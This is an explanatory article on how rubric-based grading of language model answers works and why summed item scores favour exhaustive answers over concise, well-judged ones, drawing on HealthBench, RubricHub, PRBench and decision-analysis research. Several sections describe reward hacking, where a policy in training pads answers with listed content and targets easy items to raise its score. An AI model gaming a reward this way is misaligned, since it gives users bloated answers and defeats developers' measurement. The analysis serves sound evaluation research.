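# How the number and fineness of rubric items tilt scores toward exhaustive answers

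## How is an answer scored against a rubric?

In language model grading, a rubric is a list of requirements for the answer to one prompt. An expert or a language model writes the list. Another model, the judge, then marks each requirement as met or not met in a given answer, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Benchmarks use these scores to compare models. For example, HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. More recently, developers have also used the scores in training, as the reward that a model learns to increase.

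Researchers have found that these scores tend to favour exhaustive answers. Most requirements in a typical rubric name something the answer should contain, and few concern the quality of the answer as a whole. An exhaustive answer can therefore get a higher total than a shorter one that shows better judgement, and a model trained on these totals can learn to write exhaustive answers.

### A rubric for one question

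Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a complete medical example. A man of 50 who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 to begin with, because rapid correction carries risks of its own. From that reference answer a language model wrote seven requirements, here in shortened form:

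| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids the complications of a rapid one | 4 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the lower, safer dose | 3 |
| Works the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit points to severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 |
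| Gives only the full dose and leaves out the risks of overcorrection | −1 |

Each line is an item, and its weight shows how much it matters. The last line is a penalty item, so an answer with the fault it describes loses a point.

The judge prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls for one true-or-false verdict per item, with no explanation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ask for a short explanation with each verdict. They also warn the judge that "met" on a penalty item means the fault is present, whatever the merits of the answer. This warning is useful because a penalty item can describe a virtue instead of a fault. In the science example that Gunjal and colleagues print beside the medical one, an item with weight −1 says that the answer must not treat boric acid as if it were an ionic compound. A judge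 that applied this item literally would take a point from every answer that complied.

### The sum and the single score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula:

$$R=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks the item met and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds the weights of all items met, including the negative weights of penalties. The denominator adds only the positive weights, which gives the total points available. Clipping raises any negative result to 0, and no result can exceed 1. This is the summed score, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation.

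Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question applies the formula with the patient's figures, arrives at 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. It meets the first item (5 points) and the one about the patient's values (3), and it incurs the penalty (−1). A strict judge withholds the 3 points for showing the steps because the answer never notes the lower dose, so the score is 7/22, or about 0.32. A lenient judge who credits the arithmetic gives it 10/22, or about 0.45. The answer recommends five times the reference dose, but the penalty, the only item written to catch that mistake, deducts less than a twentieth of the available points.

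Versions of the formula differ in how they treat penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for each penalty an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. On HealthBench, the same answers from one untrained model score 0.212 under the original rule and 0.474 under theirs. The choice affects comparisons much less, because for answers to a single prompt their formula only rescales and shifts the original scores, so the ranking stays the same except where scores are clipped. Gunjal and colleagues also give credit for avoiding pitfalls, which they word as good behaviour. In their training runs, they replace the numeric weights above with labels worth 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (pitfall).

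The judge can also return a degree of confidence for each item instead of a yes or no, and the formula then adds up or averages those. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an item on which the judge separates good from bad answers by a wide margin has more influence on the total than one with a narrow margin, even when the two weights are equal. They still describe summing or averaging as the default in the field.

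Holistic scoring is the main alternative. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric with its importance labels, and returns one rating. Gunjal and colleagues, who call this implicit aggregation, use a scale from 1 to 10 and convert the rating to a number between 0 and 1. No formula fixes how much each item counts. A judge that reads the 780 mEq answer can decide that the dose outweighs everything else and give it a 2, but it does not have to. Nobody can recompute the rating from a list of verdicts, as they could with a weighted sum, where the source of each point is visible. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from holistic scoring and describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

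### Item count and granularity

Two easily confused properties of a rubric affect how much scores tilt toward exhaustive answers. Item count is the number of items in the rubric, in total or of one kind. Granularity is how finely the writer has split each requirement.

Take a prompt from the training data of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and wants to know the cause. A good answer might describe the tests to expect. A rubric writer could put that requirement in one item or in four:

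| Written as one item | Written as four items |
|---|---|
| Describes the physical examination, the blood tests and the scans of neck and abdomen (8 points) | Mentions a physical examination (2 points) |
| | Mentions blood tests (2 points) |
| | Mentions a scan of the neck (2 points) |
| | Mentions a scan of the abdomen (2 points) |

An answer that covers the examination and the blood tests but leaves out the scans earns nothing under the left-hand version and 4 points under the right-hand one. Splitting therefore creates partial credit, even though the requirement and its total weight are unchanged. If the rubric's writer gives each fragment the full 8 points, which is easy to do when every item looks important by itself, the same requirement is worth 32 points instead of 8.

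The number of items in a rubric is a poor guide to how fine they are. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 items. The medical, writing and dialogue rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, taken from a public collection called RubricHub, have between 27 and 32. Thirty items might cover thirty separate matters, or only eight, split into smaller parts. Even a short rubric can be fine-grained in places. Three of the seven bicarbonate items (the formula, the steps and the patient's figures) concern a single calculation. Together they carry 11 of the 22 points, while the dose the patient should receive carries 5.

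An item's granularity can also depend on its wording. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judge to count an item with several parts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them, unless the parts follow a phrase like "such as" or "including", in which case one is enough. An item that requires "warning signs such as a stiff neck, a rash and drowsiness" is therefore much easier to meet than one that requires a stiff neck, a rash and drowsiness, though a person skimming the rubric might not notice the difference.

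Whoever writes the rubric decides how many items it has and how finely they are divided. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a procedure in which several models each draft a rubric for the same question and another model merges the drafts. The merging model is instructed to keep only the items that most drafts share, remove duplicates and not "over-decompose" what remains. Another team could give the opposite instruction and get a rubric two or three times as long for the same question.

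### What the items check

Enumerable content is material that a rubric writer can list piece by piece before seeing any answer, such as facts, warnings, drug names and steps in a procedure. A quality item requires a judgement about the whole answer, such as whether it puts the right decision first. HealthBench has some quality items, including a physician-written one for a user who writes only "My baby has a fever". It requires that the advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from going. No single sentence can satisfy that item, because the text around the advice may also distract the parent.

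Mahmoud and colleagues instead distinguish presence items from absence items. An answer meets a presence item if it contains something specific, such as at least three symptoms of a disease or advice to consult a doctor. It meets an absence item if it avoids a fault, such as medically incorrect statements or invented eligibility rules. A penalty item covers the same sort of fault, but under the summed score, an answer that avoids the fault earns points on an absence item and only avoids losing them on a penalty item.

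Their explanation of why the two kinds are hard to balance is persuasive. A rubric writer can list what an answer should contain, but an answer can become misleading, bloated or subtly false in too many ways to list in advance. Most of the weight in the rubrics they examined does fall on presence items.

The two distinctions do not match exactly. Mahmoud and colleagues count clear, jargon-free language as a presence item, but it is a quality item in the sense used here because the judge has to read the whole answer to decide on it. A large share of presence items therefore does not necessarily mean a large share of enumerable content.

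### From score to training reward

The model in training is known as the policy. Most of the work on rubric rewards trains it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in outline is simple. For each prompt the policy writes several different answers: 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The judge and the formula give each answer a score. The training program then compares every score with the average of its group,

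$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $R_j$ is the score of answer $j$, $\bar R$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive $A_j$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and moves on to the next batch of prompts.

An item that all 16 answers in a group meet, or all miss, adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, so only items that some answers meet and others miss affect the policy. The divisor in the summed score also cancels, unless clipping has changed a score, because the same rubric applies to every answer in the group. Dividing by the points available makes scores comparable between prompts but doesn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt.

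### Why rubrics replaced a single rating

Reinforcement learning made its largest recent gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* traces how developers tried to extend it to tasks with no such check, such as medical advice and long explanations. One approach trains a reward model on many pairwise choices between answers. This takes a lot of data, and the reward model tends to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. Another has a language model rate each answer directly, say from 1 to 10, but these judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and a single number doesn't show why an answer got its rating. A rubric breaks the vague question of overall quality into smaller ones that a judge can answer more reliably, and the people who write it can read and correct it.

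Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues support the switch to rubrics. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. It scored 23.9% when the reward was a plain 1-to-10 rating, 31.7% when the judge rated against a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used rubrics that a language model had written with the help of reference answers. Some of that gain may come from training on the same style of test, because HealthBench is itself a summed rubric. On a multiple-choice science exam, which has no rubric, training with rubrics also beat training with plain ratings, but by less (up to 7% in relative terms). The 35.9% came from holistic scoring, in which the judge gives one overall score, so the results are good evidence for giving the judge a rubric but much weaker evidence for adding up its verdicts on separate items.

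Adding up item scores assumes that an answer that meets more items should rank higher. This assumption usually goes unstated, but Fan and colleagues state it, and they grade scoring methods by how faithfully they reproduce that order. A physician comparing two answers to the bicarbonate question would probably look for the dose and check that it was safe rather than count items, and she might be annoyed at having to search for the dose. The sum may therefore reward things that a careful reader would not.

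## Do rubrics hold more countable items than judgements of quality?

In the two collections that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted item by item, they do, by a wide margin. The first is RubricHub, a set of about 110,000 rubrics that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced with language models. Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubrics for 500 of its prompts, 12,956 items in all, and had a language model classify each item by what the judge has to check. They then did the same for HealthBench. Their results are shares of weight, not of the number of items:

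| Category | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| List of entities | Lists at least three symptoms of a disease | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider first | 8.4% | 18.6% |
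| Style and communication | Uses clear, jargon-free language | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence items** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| **All absence items** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Half of the weight in RubricHub goes to specific assertions, which are single claims that the answer has to make. Adding lists and topic mentions brings the weight on factual content to 70.6%. HealthBench looks more balanced, with 48.9% of the weight on factual content and more than twice RubricHub's share on absence items. Part of the difference comes from penalty items, which only HealthBench has.

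But the split between presence and absence doesn't show how much weight goes to judgements of the whole answer. Judging by the printed examples, a constraint usually describes one particular fault, and the rubric's writer has to think of these faults one at a time, as with facts. The HealthBench example is an answer that puts a hormonal contraceptive under a non-hormonal heading. If we group constraints with facts and disclaimers, the two collections give a similar share of their weight to points that somebody listed in advance, 84% in RubricHub and 82% in HealthBench.

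Style and verified correctness make up most of the remainder, 15% in RubricHub and 16% in HealthBench. These figures probably overstate the weight of quality items, because the style category also includes formatting requirements. The classifier may also have missed some quality items by treating items against wordiness as constraints.

### How reliable the classification is

One language model sorted the items behind all of these figures, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no human check of its work. Some of their printed examples seem misclassified. The style category for HealthBench includes "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy", which describes patients and sets no requirement for the answer. An item on the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions is classified as a list of entities, though it reads like a specific assertion.

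People can feasibly check how rubric items are classified. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped HealthBench items by the general principle behind them and had two experts review 500 of the assignments, a tenth of the total. Agreement was 95%.

Classification errors change the 90.2% figure only if they confuse presence items with absence items, not if they confuse two kinds of presence item. For presence items to hold only half of the weight, the classifier would have to have misplaced about 40 percentage points of the weight in RubricHub, or 26 in HealthBench, all in the same direction. The imbalance is therefore very likely real, but differences of a few points between categories may not be.

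Penalties for leaving something out are harder to place. HealthBench scores under two formulas give a rough idea of how much weight its penalties carry. If $r$ is the ratio of penalty points to positive points, a score $S$ under the original rule becomes

$$S'=\frac{S+r}{1+r}$$

under the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues. The untrained model's scores of 0.212 and 0.474 imply that $r$ is about 0.5, so penalties would hold about a third of all the weight. Absence items hold only 22.5%. The scores are averages over many prompts, which makes the estimate rough, but it suggests that the classifier counted a good number of penalties as presence items.

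A penalty for failing to mention a warning sign checks for the same content as an item that awards points for mentioning it, so anyone who judges a rubric's balance by counting the items with negative points will overestimate how many of them penalize bad content.

### Other collections

Most developers publish the size of their rubrics but say less about the mix of item types. The averages in this table are the number of items divided by the number of prompts, except those for RubricHub and ResearchQA, which are published figures.

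| Collection | Subject | Prompts | Items | Items per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 |
| PRBench | Finance and law | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 |
| ResearchRubrics | Research reports | 101 | over 2,500 | about 25 |
| ResearchQA | Scholarship in 75 fields | 21,400 | about 160,000 | 7.5 |
| RubricHub, medicine and writing only | Medicine, writing | – | – | over 30 |
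| Med Evidence Bench, real-world cases | Laboratory medicine | 365 | 2,992 | 8.2 |

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 finance and legal professionals to write the questions and rubrics for *PRBench*. They sort the rubric items into 11 categories, such as legal accuracy, practical utility and handling of uncertainty. One category, supplemental insight, covers relevant information beyond the main question, but none is devoted to concision, clarity or the order of the answer.

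A judge could grade some expert rubric items almost entirely by counting. In one finance example, the user asks how to keep a bank's liquid assets above the legal minimum during a market shock without having to sell assets. The rubric awards 10 points for at least three numerical warning triggers, 10 for naming all four steps in a given list and 7 for at least two tactics for timing payments.

ResearchQA goes further in the same direction. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its items come from published survey papers, a language model's own knowledge and checks on citations. The score is the proportion of items met, which the paper fairly describes as a measure of completeness. It does not measure overall quality, though the benchmark's name doesn't make that clear.

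*ResearchRubrics* (2025) has a broader aim, with expert-written items that test clarity as well as factual grounding and sound reasoning. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that *ResearchRubrics* has 101 prompts, which implies rubrics almost as long as RubricHub's.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest departure, Med Evidence Bench, which is built from guidelines, clinical scenarios and real laboratory reports. Of its 6,411 items, 1,567 (24%) concern clinical safety. In the real-world cases, 715 of the 2,992 items describe critical errors, about two per case, and an answer that contains a safety-critical error gets no points for that case.

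This is a much larger share of faults than in RubricHub, but physicians still listed the faults in advance. The other items in these cases cover identifying information, doing calculations, finding and applying evidence, and making recommendations. None of them concerns whether the answer is easy to follow or puts the urgent matter first. Med Evidence Bench therefore departs from the usual balance of presence and absence, but much less from the usual balance of listed points and quality items. The ten models tested also avoided 95.5% of the available penalty points on average, so the error items seldom applied.

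### Why writers produce so many factual items

The standard advice on writing rubrics favours narrow items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), lists four properties that define a rubric. Two are that it divides into independent units and that different evaluators can check each unit with the same result. At the finest level, an item is a yes-or-no proposition, which the survey calls atomic. Akyürek and colleagues require atomic items too, and want a majority of readers to agree on each verdict. They also want the items together to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which makes the list long because each item covers only one aspect.

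Rubric writers have good reasons to follow this advice. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians mark the same answers and compared each physician's verdicts with a reference drawn from the others. Average agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for clinical calculations and 0.80 for whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. A writer who wants reliable verdicts will naturally prefer the calculation. Narrow items can also separate answers that would score the same under a broad item, which was one of the main reasons Li and colleagues built RubricHub.

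A judgement can also turn into many narrow items as people write rubrics for particular cases. Yang and colleagues reduced the roughly 5,000 HealthBench items on health-data tasks to 29 recurring principles. One principle is to stay faithful to the available evidence. The rubric for one conversation might require a response to report a laboratory value correctly, while the rubric for another might forbid adding symptoms that the patient never described. Each of these items is easier to check than the principle but covers only a small part of it.

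Reference answers give rubric writers more facts to turn into items. Li and colleagues give their rubric-writing model a reference answer and tell it to cover everything needed to recreate that answer's strengths. The model can turn each claim, warning and piece of advice in the text into an item, but writing items for what the answer sensibly leaves out is much harder. A doctor may have considered ten possible causes and mentioned only the two that mattered, but the text contains no record of the decision to omit the other eight.

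The later steps of the RubricHub procedure make the rubrics even longer. Here too a model merges several drafts, but it may combine two items only if their meaning is identical. It must keep "Verify code compiles" separate from "Verify code compiles without warnings", although any program that meets the second also meets the first. Another model then compares two strong answers and writes stricter items that tell them apart. Its instructions recommend concrete checks, such as whether the answer mentions a particular limitation, and rule out subjective phrases such as "better flow", so if one answer is better because it flows better, the model has to find some other difference to write down.

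These instructions still allow quality items. The sample rubric that Li and colleagues show the model includes an item for a concise answer without redundant explanations. That item is worth 5 points, the fewest of the rubric's five items.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that faults are harder to list than facts, and a penalty item in PRBench illustrates this. The item deducts points if the answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. To write it, the expert had to foresee that a model might bring up that section. An answer that discussed a different irrelevant section would lose no points. A broad item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" avoids this problem, but the judge then has to check every claim in the answer and give a single verdict on all of them.

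Li and colleagues tried adding penalties to RubricHub. A model trained with them scored 63.2 on HealthBench, against 66.2 for one trained on positive items alone, so they kept only the positive items. They attribute the lower score to the judge's inaccuracy in applying penalties, but the penalties may also have contributed. The instructions for writing them focus on omissions, such as missing cautions, structure, or pros and cons. Many of the resulting items would therefore penalise leaving out what the positive items already reward, so the experiment is weak evidence against penalties for harmful or irrelevant content.

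Faults may be easier to list in medicine than in many other fields, because physicians already know many of the dangerous errors for a given condition. Zhao and colleagues could draw on that knowledge for their 715 error items. It is much less clear what a comparable list would contain for a request to write a short story or explain a historical dispute.

### What importance weights change

Quality items' share of the weight can differ greatly from their share of the items. Suppose a rubric has 26 items, about the average in the RubricHub sample, and two of them (8%) are quality items. If each quality item is worth 10 points and the others are worth 5 each, the quality items carry 14% of the weight. If the others are worth 1 point each, that share rises to 45%. A designer using a scale from 1 to 10 can therefore favour quality items heavily, even when there are few of them.

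RubricHub doesn't seem to have used that room. The 90.2% for presence items is a share of weight, so it already reflects how important its designers considered each item. Mahmoud and colleagues do not give the share of items, so we can't tell whether the weights reduced the imbalance or made it worse.

One of RubricHub's medical rubrics shows how little effect weights can have when they are all similar. A patient recovering from ankle surgery wants to know why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. The first twelve items are worth 88 points. The item for the most likely cause, a combination of gravity and changes in circulation after surgery, is worth 10 points, or 11% of the total, compared with 8% if the weights were equal. Four other items on how the redness arises, covering pooled blood, healing tissue, weak muscles and affected nerves, are worth 26 points together. None of the twelve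 items is worth less than 5 points, so the most important counts for only twice as much as the least important.

PRBench has a wider range of weights and defines them more clearly. Its experts choose an importance level, then a weight within it. Critically important items, without which an answer would fail to address the question, get 8 to 10 points, and slightly important ones get 1 to 3. But when the points are added up, four slightly important items at 3 points each count for more than any one critical item. The experts can also be generous with the top level. In the liquidity rubric, the first four items are each worth 10 points and the next four are each worth 7.

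## Why does adding up items favour the exhaustive answer?

For example, a user who twisted an ankle yesterday might ask whether to see a doctor, and a rubric might score the answer on twelve items worth one point each. Nine items are facts: three signs of a fracture, three steps for treating the ankle at home and three points about recovery. The other three are quality items, which measure whether the answer opens with a clear recommendation, fits the symptoms the user described and is easy to act on.

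One answer opens with advice to get an X-ray today, lists the three signs of a fracture and adds one thing to do in the meantime. It meets four fact items and all three quality items, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A much longer answer contains all nine facts but puts the X-ray advice near the end, after several paragraphs that would apply to any sprain. It meets none of the quality items and scores 9/12, or 0.75. Most people with a sore ankle would probably prefer the short answer.

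Suppose the rubric's writer had put the nine facts into three broad items, one for each group of three, still at one point per item. The facts would then hold 50% of the points instead of 75%, although the writer's view of what matters is the same. The ranking of the two answers changes as well:

| Version of the rubric | Share of points for facts | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
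| Nine fact items, 1 point each | 75% | 7/12 = 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Three broad fact items, 1 point each | 50% | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Nine fact items, ⅓ point each | 50% | 4⅓/6 = 0.72 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

In the middle row, an answer meets a broad item only if it contains all three of that item's facts, so the short answer gets credit for the fracture signs but none for its one fact about home treatment. In the last row, the rubric writer keeps the nine narrow items but divides three points among them, so the short answer again gets partial credit for home treatment.

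The four facts that both answers contain have no effect on the comparison. Let $E$ be the total weight of the items that only the exhaustive answer meets, $S$ the total weight of those that only the short answer meets, and $W$ the points available. Then

$$R_{\text{exhaustive}}-R_{\text{short}}=\frac{E-S}{W}.$$

With twelve equal items, $E$ is 5 and $S$ is 3. The exhaustive answer loses only if each quality item is worth more than 1⅔ points. Its lead also depends on how many of its extra facts the rubric's writer happened to list. With equal weights, the two answers would tie if the rubric listed only three of the five.

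### A category's share of the points

For any category of items $c$, such as facts or quality items, the share of the points is

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{n_c\,\bar w_c}{\sum_k n_k\,\bar w_k},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in the category and $\bar w_c$ their average weight. Rubric writers usually think about the weights, because they have to choose a number for each item. The item count mostly follows from how finely they happened to write, yet doubling it has the same effect on the share as doubling every weight in the category.

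If a writer splits an item into $k$ parts that each keep its full weight $w$, as could happen with the car-accident rubric, the item's share rises from $w/W$ to

$$\frac{kw}{W+(k-1)w}.$$

If a rubric item worth 10 of 100 points is split into four items worth 10 points each, the four together make up 31% of the total, up from 10% for the original item. The rest of the rubric falls from 90% to 69%.

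People who build composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one figure for ranking countries, have the same problem. One index of technological achievement, for example, combines patents, internet use, years of schooling and several other measures. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that giving all variables equal weight makes dimensions with more variables count for more, which can unbalance the index. It adds that equal weights can hide the lack of any basis for choosing weights.

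Two of the handbook's other warnings also apply to rubrics. Some index builders give extra weight to statistics that are reliable and widely available, which can bias the index against whatever is hard to measure. Rubric writers take the same risk when they prefer items that are easy for a judge to check. Other index builders ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. According to the handbook, this works best for at most 10 to 12 indicators, and a much longer list puts serious mental strain on the experts. Many of RubricHub's rubrics have far more items than that.

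### What happens when people split an objective

Decision analysts studied the effect of splitting in the 1980s, in work on choices with several conflicting objectives, such as which traffic plan a city should adopt. The analyst divides each objective into attributes, asks people how much weight each attribute deserves and rates every option on every attribute. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the usual formula for the value of an option $x$:

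$$v(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

Here $v_i(x_i)$ is the option's rating on attribute $i$, from 0 to 1. The formula is the summed score, with ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The main difference is that analysts usually scale the weights to add up to one, and an objective's weight is by definition the sum of its attributes' weights. So in theory, describing an objective in more detail should not change its weight.

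In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested whether dividing an objective into more attributes increases its weight. They split the same three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes in all and asked people to weight them. The objectives split in more detail got significantly more weight. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though somewhat less with those that relied on holistic judgements. The researchers suggest that people notice an attribute more, and think of it more readily, when it is spelled out in detail.

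A rubric writer who forgets to divide an item's weight among its parts can fix that with arithmetic. But the experiment suggests that a writer who reconsiders how much weight each part deserves will still tend to give the parts too much.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes instead that people start by dividing the weight equally, then move towards the weights they believe are right but stop too early. Someone weighting the twelve ankle items this way would start with 75% on the facts. If they thought the facts deserved 50% and moved only halfway there, they would end up at 62.5%.

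Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen later objected, in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), that the earlier experiments relied on averages over large groups, which don't describe individuals and tend towards even weights. Pöyhönen's thesis gives an example with two objectives, one divided into two attributes and the other into four. On average, people gave the second objective a weight of 0.47 when they weighted it directly, but the weights of its four attributes added up to 0.64. One person in the same group was almost perfectly consistent, giving it 0.77 directly and 0.79 in parts.

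*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a further experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. One cause is that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes and only partly how far apart they are in importance. Pöyhönen describes a typical case with four attributes. If the method starts from 10 points for the least important attribute, a person might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If it starts from 100 points for the most important, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. After scaling, the top attribute has 50% of the weight under the first method and 29% under the second.

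A similar habit could explain why the weights are so close together in the rubric for the patient recovering from ankle surgery.

The objection to averages is weaker for training than for a single decision, because a policy learns from thousands of rubrics and a tendency that shows up only on average still affects it. A bigger gap in the evidence is that these experiments tested people, mostly students. Language models write many of the rubrics that developers use in training, and they may or may not show the same tendency.

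### Nominal and effective weights

The number beside an item is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between answers' scores, and the two can differ greatly. For example, an item that every answer meets has an effective weight of zero, whatever its nominal weight.

The judge also affects how much each item counts. Fan and colleagues define an item's reward gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that really meet the item, minus the average it gives to those that don't. An item with weight $w_k$ and gain $\Delta_k$ has an effective coefficient of $w_k\Delta_k$. They estimated the gains for one judge, Mistral-7B, on a dataset that records which answers truly meet each item. With yes-or-no verdicts, the average gain was 0.71 and the standard deviation was about 0.37, so the judge separated the answers far better on some items than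 on others. Suppose a quality item has a weight of 3 and a gain of 0.4, and a fact item has a weight of 2 and a gain of 0.9. Their effective coefficients are 1.2 and 1.8, so the fact item counts for more despite its lower weight.

Quality items may well have lower gains. Physicians in the Med Evidence Bench study agreed less about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly than about calculations, and a language model probably finds these judgements harder too. But Fan and colleagues don't compare gains by type of item.

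Rescaling every item to the same gain is the obvious correction, but it mostly made the ordering worse. With the judge's raw scores, the share of answer groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share fell slightly on the first dataset and rose slightly on the second, by less than one percentage point in each case. Rescaling did worse partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that item. Because the right order here depends only on the number of items met, the experiment can't show whether equal gains would bring scores closer to a careful reader's judgment.

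Overlap between items can raise their joint effective weight. Under the OECD handbook's rule for composite indicators, if two indicators with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of $w_1+w_2$. Likewise, an answer to the bicarbonate question can meet all three items about the calculation with one piece of knowledge.

Items about different facts can also behave like overlapping ones if the same answers tend to meet them all. Suppose half of all answers meet each of the twelve ankle items, nine for facts and three for quality. If each fact appears independently of the others, the points for facts have a standard deviation of 1.5 across answers. If long answers contain all nine facts and short ones contain none, it is 4.5. For the quality items, the corresponding figures are 0.87 and 1.5. There are three times as many fact items as quality items, but the spread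 of fact points can range from equal to that of quality points, when only the quality items move together, to about five times as large, when only the facts do. Real rubrics probably tend towards the upper end, because a longer answer has more room for every fact.

A strong correlation doesn't prove that two items duplicate each other. In the handbook's example, an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they could still measure different stages of adoption. The handbook recommends considering what the indicators mean as well as the statistics. For a rubric, that means reading the items, since two items about unrelated facts may correlate only because long answers contain both facts.

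### Why extra text costs so little

A writer can meet a presence item by adding a sentence but will seldom lose one that way. Suppose a new sentence has a probability $q_i$ of meeting item $i$, which is worth $w_i$ points and which the answer has so far missed. The expected gain is $\sum_i q_i w_i$ points, and the answer loses no points unless the sentence triggers a penalty or makes it fail an absence or quality item. Ten sentences that each have a 10% chance of meeting a one-point item add one point on average, as much as a quality item in the ankle rubric, but the reader has to read all ten, most of which met no item.

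Adding material on a guess that the rubric rewards it can raise the score even when the guess is wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that correct and relevant material that matched no rubric item still raised the reward in medicine, science, dialogue and writing.

There are exceptions. A new sentence might contradict an earlier one, or the judge might overlook a fact in a very long answer. An item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" also puts a price on every additional claim, but an answer can only fail it once. If the item is worth $a$ points and each sentence has a probability $e$ of containing an error that the judge notices, the expected cost of one more sentence after $n$ others is

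$$a\,e\,(1-e)^n.$$

With $a=5$ and $e=2\%$, the first sentence loses 0.10 points on average, enough to cancel a 10% chance of meeting a one-point item. After 50 sentences, adding another loses only 0.036 points on average, because the answer has probably lost the five-point item already. The penalty therefore deters extra text least in the longest answers. Extra text also gains less as fewer items remain unmet, but with a longer rubric this happens later.

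### Equal points for unequal difficulty

So far the argument applies to any answer that someone scores with a sum. In training there is a further problem, because the policy changes in response to its scores. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy meets item $i$, the expected score, leaving clipping aside, is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}.$$

Raising $p_i$ by one percentage point adds the same amount to the expected score whether the item is easy or hard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a medical rubric that awards equal credit for a correct triage decision, about how urgently the patient needs care, and a reminder to drink enough water. The triage decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't do reliably, whereas it can already write the reminder easily. Maximising the expected score gives no preference to the triage decision,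 so the easiest items are the natural target. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a convergence proof about the optimiser, and checks it before any training by editing answers to see how the reward changes.

GRPO gives easy items another advantage, because the policy learns about an item only from groups in which some answers meet it and others don't. Suppose the policy makes the right triage decision in 2% of its answers and includes the reminder in 30%. With eight answers per group, the answers differ on the triage decision in about 15% of groups and on the reminder in about 94%. The policy therefore gets useful feedback on the reminder about six times as often.

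As the OECD handbook explains, a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange between items, though people usually think of it as a measure of importance. Larger weights for hard items therefore don't do what most people intend. This is why four slightly important items could outweigh a critical one in PRBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the term "compensation" for when an answer makes up for a missed important item by meeting easier ones.

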